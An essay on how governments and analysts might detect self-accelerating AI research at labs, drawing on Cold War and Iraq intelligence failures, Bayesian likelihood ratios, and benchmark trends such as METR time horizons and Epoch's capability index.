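AI research is even easier to conceal than weapons work at a vaccine plant, because a lab uses the same chips and often the same models to serve customers, write ordinary software and develop its next system. An observer who counts the buildings or measures their electricity use will have trouble telling these activities apart. Sverdlovsk also shows that two competing explanations can persist for years when one party controls the records needed to decide between them.

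### Operation RYaN: a machine for finding alarms

In May 1981, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told a closed meeting of his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence set up an operation to detect the preparations, called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". RYaN used an explicit worst-case method. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997) links this method to the trauma of June 1941, when Germany invaded after Stalin had received repeated warnings and chosen a reassuring interpretation of them.

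The reasoning resembled Grabo's, since an attacker must prepare and can't hide every preparation. But the signs were often poorly chosen. Moscow told the KGB's London station to monitor the price of blood, expecting it to rise as hospitals stocked up for war, although British donors give blood for free. It also told the station to look for mass slaughter of cattle. Fischer found a precedent in 1941, when Soviet intelligence watched mutton prices in occupied Europe. It assumed the German army would need sheepskin coats to fight in a Russian winter, so it would slaughter sheep and flood the market with meat. Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter.

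In both cases, someone devised a clever indicator without checking that the adversary would do what it was meant to detect. Any British nurse could have explained that the price of blood was useless as an indicator because Britain didn't pay blood donors.

The KGB's list of possible signs of nuclear war kept growing. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, publishes East German secret police records that include a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators, some of which concerned the White House parking lot. In 1986, East Germany's foreign intelligence service reported that it covered 226 of them to varying degrees. The two services apparently never ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights. The records also don't show how many signs, or which ones, would have amounted to a warning.

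The incentives for reporting were a bigger problem than the list itself. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Those reports alarmed headquarters in Moscow, which demanded more. Officers would look lazy if they sent nothing, and Moscow had asked for even doubtful reports, so the reports it received reflected its own instructions more than NATO's activity.

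A false alarm from RYaN could have been extremely dangerous. US Pershing II missiles, due in West Germany in late 1983, could reach Soviet territory in an estimated four to six minutes. The KGB told its stations that RYaN now lay at the core of Soviet military strategy, and Fischer infers that the Soviet command meant to destroy the missiles first if RYaN indicated an attack. By August 1984 even the people running the system had doubts. The KGB's Lev Shapkin raised the problem of being deceived by the indicators, and his East German counterpart Markus Wolf wanted constant checks on whether a development really was a crisis.

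How close RYaN came to causing a disaster is still disputed. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons and would have matched several items on the later list. A US presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that Soviet leaders had feared a first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise. The historian Simon Miles disputes that the exercise set off a military alert. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* reports his finding that the alert of forces in East Germany and Poland had begun and ended before Able Archer started. Andropov had said privately in 1981 that Washington was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Fischer later wrote that the stark tone of the KGB cables had mesmerised most commentators, himself above all. The claim that RYaN nearly started a nuclear war looks weak, but its faults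 as a warning system are well documented.

A US intelligence estimate in May 1984 mistakenly treated the Soviet war scare mainly as propaganda. It reasonably noted that Soviet forces were not on general alert. But American officials also knew that the United States had no plan to attack, and many found it hard to imagine that anyone sincerely thought otherwise. A lab or government that is sure of its own good intentions could misread a rival's alarm about its AI in the same way.

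The KGB kept RYaN running for years after the reason for it had gone. When the KGB finally cancelled it in November 1991, its stations were still filing reports every two weeks. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, said these reports amounted to announcing that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

### Iraq: when finding nothing counts as evidence

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to find the weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

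Much of the evidence about Iraq's weapons programmes could have supported either conclusion. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they suited ordinary artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whom American intelligence had not interviewed and who later admitted that he had lied. Several documents repeated the claim, so it looked better supported than it was.

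The analysts understandably assumed the worst. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than anyone had thought, and Iraq then spent years obstructing and deceiving them. The agencies had missed a real programme and were determined not to miss another. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found little, many officials saw this as further proof of how well Iraq hid things, so no inspection result could have changed their minds.

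Flyorov also treated an absence as a sign of concealment, and he was right, so the inference isn't always bad. But he was comparing the silence with a known habit of publishing, and a few ordinary fission papers would have counted against his theory. In Iraq, finding weapons would have confirmed the theory, but empty warehouses were not counted against it. An observer who believes that a lab is hiding an intelligence explosion can make the same mistake by treating an impressive model as proof of it and a disappointing one as proof that the lab is withholding a better model.

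The joint estimate included dissents from the Energy and State Departments. Officials making the public case for war mostly left them out, so the public heard a claim disputed among specialists as if it were fact.

### Betts, Dahl and whether design can help

Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that reorganising intelligence services cannot prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, people's judgements are ambivalent, and reforms made after a disaster weaken over time. He also thought that the worst failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts who miss relevant data. If so, organising warning indicators better would address the smaller problem.

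Betts was also pessimistic about the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis, devil's advocates, merging agencies, and rewards or penalties for analysts. He thought some would take more time than leaders have, and the rest would solve one problem by creating another. RYaN supports his criticism of worst-case analysis. Colleagues soon stop listening to a devil's advocate because they learn that disagreeing is his job. Israel's military intelligence set up a unit after 1973 to challenge prevailing views, but the attack of 2023 still surprised the country. One failure in fifty years doesn't prove that the unit was useless, but it fits the prediction that reforms become less effective over time.

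Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, is more hopeful in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. He compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that somebody stopped, which avoids the bias of studying only disasters. He found that the difference was whether specific, tactical intelligence reached a decision-maker willing to act on it. Leaders often ask for strategic warning, but he found that it tends to be too general to create urgency. He rejects the idea that warnings usually fail because they get lost in noise or because analysts lack imagination.

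He mainly contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, six months later. US Navy codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF" and suspected that this was Midway, but officials in Washington had doubts. The codebreakers arranged for Midway to radio, without encryption, that it was short of fresh water. Soon they read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, trusted their work and had his carriers waiting.

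Dahl treats the receptiveness of commanders as the main difference between the two battles. Kahn's account suggests another difference, that by Midway the navy was reading messages that contained the plan. These differences are hard to separate because specific intelligence also makes leaders receptive. In Dahl's terrorism cases, such as the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa and the attacks of 11 September 2001, a lack of specific information was about as much to blame as unreceptive officials.

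Leaders also cannot always wait for that kind of information. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, points out that intelligence is not designed to predict specific events and that any label of high or low confidence is subjective. Self-accelerating research may offer no equivalent of the attack order, only a rate of progress that rises from month to month. The most specific evidence would be a lab's internal measurement of that rate, so following Dahl's advice would depend on whether outsiders can get access to it.

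Betts says no design will prevent every failure, and Dahl says some arrangements succeed more often than others. Both can be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Dahl's claim is enough to justify a government's effort in deciding how to watch AI labs.

### Design lessons for watching AI labs

Pearl Harbor suggests working out which questions public material can answer before hiring analysts. Analysts can probably establish from such material that a lab has handed most of its coding to AI. If funders want to know how fast the lab's unreleased models are improving, the money is better spent on obtaining a right to see the data. Midway also shows that an investigator can sometimes create the missing evidence. For example, an evaluator could give a lab's staff a fixed research task and time them with and without the lab's internal models.

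One lesson of the 1973 war is that the people watching a lab should record why they think its research is or isn't accelerating, which observation would change their minds, and when they will look again. Another is that the first response to an alarm should be small. Israel had to call up soldiers in response to its alarm that spring, whereas a government worried about a lab can begin by asking it for figures. If the alarm turns out to be false, the government has used some staff time and can still respond to the next one.

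Noticing a silence, as Flyorov did, requires an existing record of what each lab normally publishes. Once a subject disappears from publication, it is more useful to look for a different kind of evidence, such as the Soviet government had from its spies, than to guess how advanced the hidden work is.

Sverdlovsk is the strongest argument for rules about keeping records. Nobody knew in advance that the wind and the victims' locations would settle the matter. A lab should therefore keep dated logs of its training runs, its internal deployments and how it divides its computing power, even when nobody has asked for them. The government needs the right to inspect these logs before a dispute begins, because a company with something to hide has every reason to contest access afterward.

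An observer can avoid RYaN's worst faults without much effort. People who know how AI labs work should test each proposed indicator by asking whether a lab with accelerating research would behave that way, and whether an ordinary lab would too. Collectors need to be able to report that nothing unusual has happened without looking idle. Their managers should judge them on accuracy over time and remove indicators that never distinguish accelerating labs from ordinary ones.

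To avoid repeating the Iraq intelligence failure, analysts should trace each claim to its original source. If ten articles about a breakthrough at a lab all rely on one anonymous employee, they should count as one source. Every version of the assessment, including any one-page summary for a minister, should present dissenting views alongside the main conclusion.

These lessons conflict. Israel suffered in 1973 because it waited for clearer evidence of an attack, and the United States went to war in 2003 without waiting for clearer evidence of Iraqi weapons. No single threshold for acting would have been right in both cases. A government can ease the conflict by requiring stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if mistaken, so that weak signs lead only to questions and inspections.

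## How to judge whether an indirect sign is informative

Most signs of self-accelerating research also appear at labs where research is not accelerating. A lab may publish less, hold back a model or hire fewer junior engineers for ordinary commercial reasons. Before a government acts on such a sign, even just by asking questions, someone has to work out how much the sign should change their view of whether research is accelerating itself.

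A good indicator has a high likelihood ratio, meaning it appears much more often when research is accelerating than when it is not. It also reaches outsiders without much delay, is independent of the signs they already have, and is expensive for a company to fake.

### From a sign to a probability

CIA analysts experimented with this kind of arithmetic in the late 1960s and 1970s. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If they are twice as likely to do this when war is imminent as when it is not, the movement has a likelihood ratio of 2. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very simple form:

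new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI has doubled a lab's pace. She then learns that the lab has stopped hiring junior engineers. She thinks there was a 60% chance of this if AI had doubled the pace and a 20% chance if it had not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

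People often expect a higher answer because they have the 60% in mind. It may help to imagine 1,000 labs in the same position. A hundred have doubled their pace because of AI, and 60 of those have stopped hiring juniors. But 180 of the other 900 have also stopped hiring juniors. So only 60 of the 240 labs that show the sign, or a quarter, have doubled their pace because of AI.

A sign can also be nearly worthless if it is likely to appear either way. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives the example of a remark by Israel's finance minister that the economy was one of "war and scarcity". An analyst might think the minister 99% likely to say this if Israel was planning an attack, and 80% likely if not. The remark would then raise a 10% probability of attack to only 12%. A lab's announcement that AI writes most of its code is now similarly weak evidence, since we would expect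 it whether or not progress had sped up.

If seeing a sign raises the probability, not seeing it must lower that probability. In the hiring example, an observer who finds that the lab is still recruiting juniors should go from 10% down to about 5%. The analysts who treated empty Iraqi warehouses as proof of concealment did not make this adjustment. It is easy to overlook because news reports cover events and rarely mention that nothing happened. Schweitzer's team sometimes accounted for this by adding an item to the list for how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only these events would occur.

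The theorem doesn't determine the starting probability. If the observer had started at 2%, the hiring news would have raised her estimate to about 6%, and if she had started at 40%, to 67%. People also started from different expectations when METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Mowshowitz had already expected something close to METR's answer and changed his mind only slightly. People can agree on the strength of a piece of evidence and still reach different conclusions because they started from different estimates. The odds form at least shows whether they disagree about the starting estimate or the evidence.

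### Does the method work?

In August 1969, several US intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how the CIA used the scare to test two ways of estimating the chance of an attack. Six senior analysts gave starting probabilities that ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week in September they updated their estimates by intuition. They also judged how likely each of the week's events would have been with and without a coming attack, and a modified version of Bayes' theorem turned those judgements into a second estimate.

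The Soviet Union did not attack, so lower probabilities were closer to the truth. The calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one for five of the six analysts, and always higher for the sixth, who had started at 85%.

One war that didn't happen is very little evidence, and Fisk doesn't claim that the method forecasts better in general. Schweitzer's later project on the Middle East had the same limitation. It gave low probabilities to several kinds of hostilities, and none occurred, so nobody found out whether it would have warned of one.

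Fisk was more confident about the value of the written record. Before the experiment, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and no one could check. Afterwards, the record showed that one analyst thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking was irrelevant, while another saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Having such a record is probably the main benefit when judging AI labs too. Nobody has a set of past cases to show how often a sign appears with and without self-accelerating research, so the likelihood ratios are educated guesses, but writing them down lets others challenge them.

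### Two signs or one?

Suppose the observer, now at 25%, sees another sign with a likelihood ratio of 3. If it is independent of the first, the odds go from 1:3 to 1:1, and the probability rises to 50%. A third independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 75%. The main reason to collect weak signs is that a few of them can together make a strong case.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if, under each hypothesis, the first sign doesn't affect the chance of seeing the second. Suppose the first sign was a leak from an employee, and a second newspaper now reports the same leak. It would probably have done so whether or not the leak was accurate, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 25%. Someone who counted five articles about one leak as five separate signs would raise the probability from 10% to 96%, rather than to 25%.

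The CIA teams handled overlap between items by hand. One of Fisk's analysts listed a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions, and another listed a war-related contact between the two governments. Both meant the same event, so the master list had a single entry for it. Schweitzer told analysts who thought two items overlapped to rate only one of them.

A common cause is harder to notice when the signs come from different sources. In the same month, a lab might raise its prices, limit how much customers can use its models and postpone a release. All three could be signs that it is diverting chips to automated research, but an ordinary chip shortage would also produce all three. Once the observer has allowed for a shortage, the second and third signs add little to the first.

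### How far behind outsiders are

If a lab has doubled its pace and waits four months to release a model, it makes what used to be eight months' worth of progress before the public sees that model.

Old evidence also loses value. Zlotnick points out that a hypothesis about current Soviet policy changes slightly between January and February, so the evidence from January bears on it less. Schweitzer's team dropped old items and recalculated from a fixed span of recent evidence. At a lab whose pace is increasing, facts about how staff work will go out of date sooner than they used to.

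The release gap is only part of the delay, because an observer also has to wait for enough models to fit a new trend line and compare its slope with the old one. A single model's score isn't enough to show that the pace has changed, since it may be high or low by luck.

For illustration, suppose that she knows the old pace was 15 points a year on some index of capability, and that the true pace has risen to 30. The lab finishes a model every two months, and scores scatter around the trend by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The uncertainty in the new slope, its standard error, is:

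standard error = s ÷ (g × √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12))

Here s is the scatter, measured in points, g is the number of months between models, and n is the number of models since the change. With five models, n(n² − 1) ÷ 12 is 10, and the standard error is 3 ÷ (2 × √10), or 0.47 points a month. The real difference between the two slopes is 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, which is 2.6 times the standard error.

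| Models since the change | Months from first to last | Standard error (points a month) | Difference between slopes, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.47 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.36 | 3.5 |

If the pace had not changed, luck alone would produce a difference of 1.2 standard errors or more about one time in eight. Someone who watches several labs and checks again after each release would get frequent false alarms. Luck produces a difference of 2.6 or more only about once in 200 times, so it is reasonable to believe the result after five models. Waiting for five models takes about eight months, and the release gap adds four. By the time an outsider can be fairly confident, the lab has spent a year making progress that would have taken two years at the old pace.

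A smaller speedup takes much longer to detect. If the pace had risen by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the observer would need nine models and 16 months to reach the same confidence. Less noisy tests make detection faster. If the scatter were 1.5 points instead of 3, three models would give a difference of 2.4 standard errors. That is nearly as good as five models with the noisier test, and the observer would have the result four months sooner.

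The formula is hard to apply to real cases because the old pace is itself an estimate, and analysts may be tempted to choose the date of the supposed change after looking at the scores. The blog post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that benchmarks for AI research can saturate quickly, which means that models get close to full marks and further progress stops showing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration also varied with the method used to analyse the benchmarks, from 1.1 to 2.9.

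Scores for unreleased models can also change the conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks that in November 2026, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still have argued that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The scores for the internal models ruled that out.

### A faster pace may have another cause

A steeper slope doesn't show that AI caused it. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that one widely used index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools were helping researchers much. Popst suspects the acceleration is temporary and comes from labs scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify behind a jump in capability came from human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company's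 admission that this was both its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lab's pace has doubled because of AI, a 10% chance that it has doubled for some other reason, such as more chips, and an 80% chance that it hasn't changed. The observer waits for five models and raises the alarm if the new slope exceeds the old by at least two standard errors. She will raise it about 74% of the time if the pace has doubled, whatever the cause, and about 2% of the time if it hasn't changed. After an alarm, the chance that the pace has doubled is almost 90%, but the chance that it has doubled because of AI is only about 45%. More models would make her surer that the pace has doubled, but to identify the cause she needs other evidence, such as how many chips the lab used.

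### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

If a company benefits when people believe a claim, it may produce easily made signs of it whether or not the claim is true. Such a sign can then appear in either case, so its likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

AI companies have reasons to overstate how fast they are progressing. Investors pay more for a share of the likely winner, and good researchers would rather join it. CSET notes that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. They can do this without inventing anything, by publishing the impressive measurements and leaving out the dull ones.

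Companies also have reasons to understate how much AI is speeding up their research. A company may have promised to take costly precautions once its models pass a certain threshold, and alarming figures invite regulation and may alert competitors that a method works. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how this could look. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company expressed less certainty in the private version. It gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed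 that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, and the difference between them doesn't prove a motive. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a factor of 1.2 or 1.97, and a reader would want to respond to those differently.

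A company's statement is more informative when the company had something to lose by making it. A claim of very fast progress is stronger evidence in a safety report, where it may trigger obligations, than in a pitch to investors. An admission that progress has slowed is stronger evidence in the pitch, where it may discourage investment.

Surveys of staff are easy to run but hard to interpret. After Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a fourfold increase in output, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. Without those details, an outsider can't judge how often staff at a lab with modest gains would give the same answer, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

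Statements that are easy to make still deserve some weight. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people, since insiders had been loudly saying much the same thing for some time.

An expensive action can be much stronger evidence than a boast, even if it is rare. Suppose that 90% of self-accelerating labs boast about their progress and so do 70% of other labs. A boast then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 and raises the probability that a lab is self-accelerating from 10% to 12.5%. Suppose also that 30% of self-accelerating labs turn away paying customers to free up chips for research, but only 3% of other labs do. Turning away customers then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability from 10% to 53%. Its absence is only weak evidence against self-acceleration, because most self-accelerating labs in this example never do it.

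### When a measure becomes a target

An indicator that is hard to fake today may become easier to fake once people act on it. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

If a government started inspecting any lab where AI writes more than 95% of the code, a lab at 97% could ask engineers to retype a few lines in each file, or count code as human-written if a person approved it. Labs above and below the threshold would then report 94%, and the figure would no longer distinguish them. A company could similarly make its release gap look short by selling its newest model to ten customers at a very high price and calling that a public release.

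It helps to combine measures that are hard to manipulate together. A lab can relabel its code fairly easily, but it would have more trouble changing its computing logs, payroll and test results so that they all still agreed. Inspectors can also ask for the raw records instead of a summary figure, and make some checks unannounced.

The people monitoring the signs can also distort the figures. In Schweitzer's early studies, each analyst's name appeared beside the curve his judgements produced, and a few analysts chose probabilities that would push the curve where they wanted it. The problem almost disappeared after the team removed the names and gave everyone a separate chart for stating their opinions directly.

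### When rival theories predict the same data

A sign's likelihood ratio depends on which hypotheses it is meant to distinguish. In July 2025, CSET held a workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards systems far more capable than people or slower progress that would level off. CSET's report, published in January 2026, describes four theories of automation that led them to talk past each other. The last column of this table lists what would count in favour of each theory.

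| Theory | What happens | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next | People do less of every kind of research work while progress keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | AI takes over the research, but the results are too meagre to keep the loop going | Automation keeps rising while models improve more slowly |
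| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the rest hold back the whole | The same human tasks remain the bottleneck year after year |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Researchers keep moving to tasks that did not exist before |

All four theories predict that, in the early stages, AI will write more code, run more experiments and make staff more productive. Evidence of this can show that automation is under way, but it does little to distinguish an explosion from Amdahl's law, because the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

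Each side can also explain away results that don't fit its view. In CSET's example, a sceptic takes models' struggles with a mouse and keyboard as a sign that their intelligence is limited. An optimist replies that the models only need better software tools and will soon catch up. Sceptics can likewise dismiss each newly automated task as one of the easy ones.

Zlotnick met the same difficulty in military warning. Suppose a large country has threatened a small neighbour for months and now moves troops to the border. By this time nobody thinks it is acting normally, and the only serious alternative to invasion is that it wants to frighten its neighbour into giving in. It would move troops in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the troop movement barely changes the odds of invasion even though it is the most dramatic sign so far. Similarly, once everyone accepts that AI models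 do most of the coding, the serious alternative to an intelligence explosion is that people remain the bottleneck, and nearly all of the same headlines would appear either way.

An observer trying to tell the theories apart should look at the work people still do. CSET suggests tracking how often people review or correct the AI's work, and whether they keep having to take on new kinds of task. It also suggests comparing the computing power used for experiments designed mainly by AI with that used for experiments designed mainly by people, which would indicate how far managers trust the AI's judgement.

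Under Amdahl's law, if AI can't speed up half of a lab's research, the whole can go at most twice as fast. A fourfold speedup without more staff or chips would mean that the half AI supposedly couldn't speed up was also taking less time.

Another approach is to measure how quickly AI moves from easier research tasks to harder ones. CSET arranges these tasks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction of research. If each rung takes less time than the last, an explosion becomes more likely, while a long stall at the third rung, having ideas, would favour the sceptics. But when its report came out, CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. It also warned that there may be little evidence of progress on them until shortly before full automation.

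The tests therefore conflict. Benchmarks can give early notice, because a model must be able to do a task before a lab can delegate it, but they don't show how the lab works. Records of how the lab works distinguish better between the theories, but they come later, and the company holds them. Even these records may be inconclusive. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

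One inexpensive precaution is to ask people on each side, before any data arrive, how likely they think a particular result is, such as a lab's researchers correcting the AI half as often a year from now. If the optimists answer 80% and the sceptics 20%, the result will have a likelihood ratio of 4 between their views and is worth some trouble to obtain. If both answer 70%, the money would be better spent measuring something else.

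## What published models and benchmarks reveal

Anyone with enough money can test a public AI model. Most outside estimates of the pace of progress come from such tests, whose results analysts combine into an index or convert into the length of task a model can complete. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for another measure, pretraining loss, which labs usually keep private. Each of these measures can show a change of pace, but larger models, new training methods and flawed tests can produce the same pattern as AI-driven acceleration.

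### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids the saturation of single benchmarks by combining many into one scale. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the number of benchmarks at 37 in spring 2026.

The method resembles the statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

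expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, and an older model scores 73% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The formula places this model one unit above the easy benchmark and two units below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. A newer model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, which places it two units above the older model. The newer model never took the easy benchmark, but we can predict that it would score about 95% there. With enough such overlaps, analysts can compare models released years apart.

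The size of a point is a convention, as it is for IQ, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. If the slope doubles, models are gaining points twice as fast, but their usefulness isn't necessarily growing twice as fast.

Saturated tests can still make the index less reliable. On the formula's scale, going from 95% to 98% is almost as large an improvement as going from 50% to 73%. On a test with 100 questions, that improvement depends on three answers, and a few faulty questions could hide it. The index therefore needs harder benchmarks regularly, and the choice of benchmarks affects its slope. If new ones mostly test the skills that labs are training hardest, such as coding, progress will look faster.

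Epoch AI has tested whether a straight line or a line with a bend fits the data better. It found an acceleration around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Labs were also using more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and more computing power for each answer. These changes came within a few months of one another, so the bend isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

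One of Epoch AI's measures showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Comparing results on tests that labs train for with results on tests they probably ignore is a good way to detect narrow tuning. But a test with such strict limits may also miss real progress.

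### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an index score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which a model succeeds on 50% of attempts. Models often work several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours would give four hours. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

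chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

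The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. At those rates, they doubled every seven or eight months before 2024 and about every three and a half months afterward. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because labs can't keep increasing the share of computing power they devote to reinforcement learning. If so, the faster growth came from a one-time shift in how labs use computing power.

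By 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed the wide interval to a nearly saturated test and a shortage of very long tasks.

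Under this formula, the horizon estimate is sensitive to the success rate measured on long tasks. Todd estimates that Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about one hour. A curve that passes through 80% at one hour and 50% at 12 hours is very shallow, and still predicts 40% success at 24 hours. If luck or faulty tasks raised the measured success rate on long tasks by ten percentage points, the horizon would roughly double. METR (2026) had expanded the test to 228 tasks by January, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more, so ten points amounts to about three tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

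The growth rate of the time horizon matters more for detecting acceleration than the horizon itself, and it is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes every task look twice as long affects old and new models alike. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which might change the doubling time. Those testers' quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and so make recent progress look slower.

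Ramez Naam argues more broadly that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also warns that its own tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. This suggests that a faster trend on benchmarks may exaggerate any speedup in research.

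### Was Claude Mythos Preview a one-off?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the new model represented about six months of normal progress. But when an outside analyst converted the score to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos Preview was roughly on the existing trend.

A reader of Todd's post pointed out that both measurements used Anthropic's data. They seem to disagree because the comparisons differed. Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier ones, while the converted chart also included models from OpenAI and Google. Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the index, so it could have made an unusually large jump and only caught up with the industry.

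There were good reasons to think the jump was a one-off. A single model is little evidence of a trend. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. An unusually large increase in computing power brings forward some of a company's future progress, but the company can't repeat it every few months. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on Anthropic's old trend line. That is weaker evidence for a one-off than it looks, because Opus 4.7 was probably a smaller model and came too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development.

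Those who suspected a new trend could point out that Opus 4.6 arrived less than three months after Opus 4.5 and was clearly better at real-world tasks. They also theorized that horizons might keep growing faster, because a model that learns to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may be able to do the same over several months. One reader objected that being able to handle a project of several weeks does not make a junior programmer ready to direct one that lasts years.

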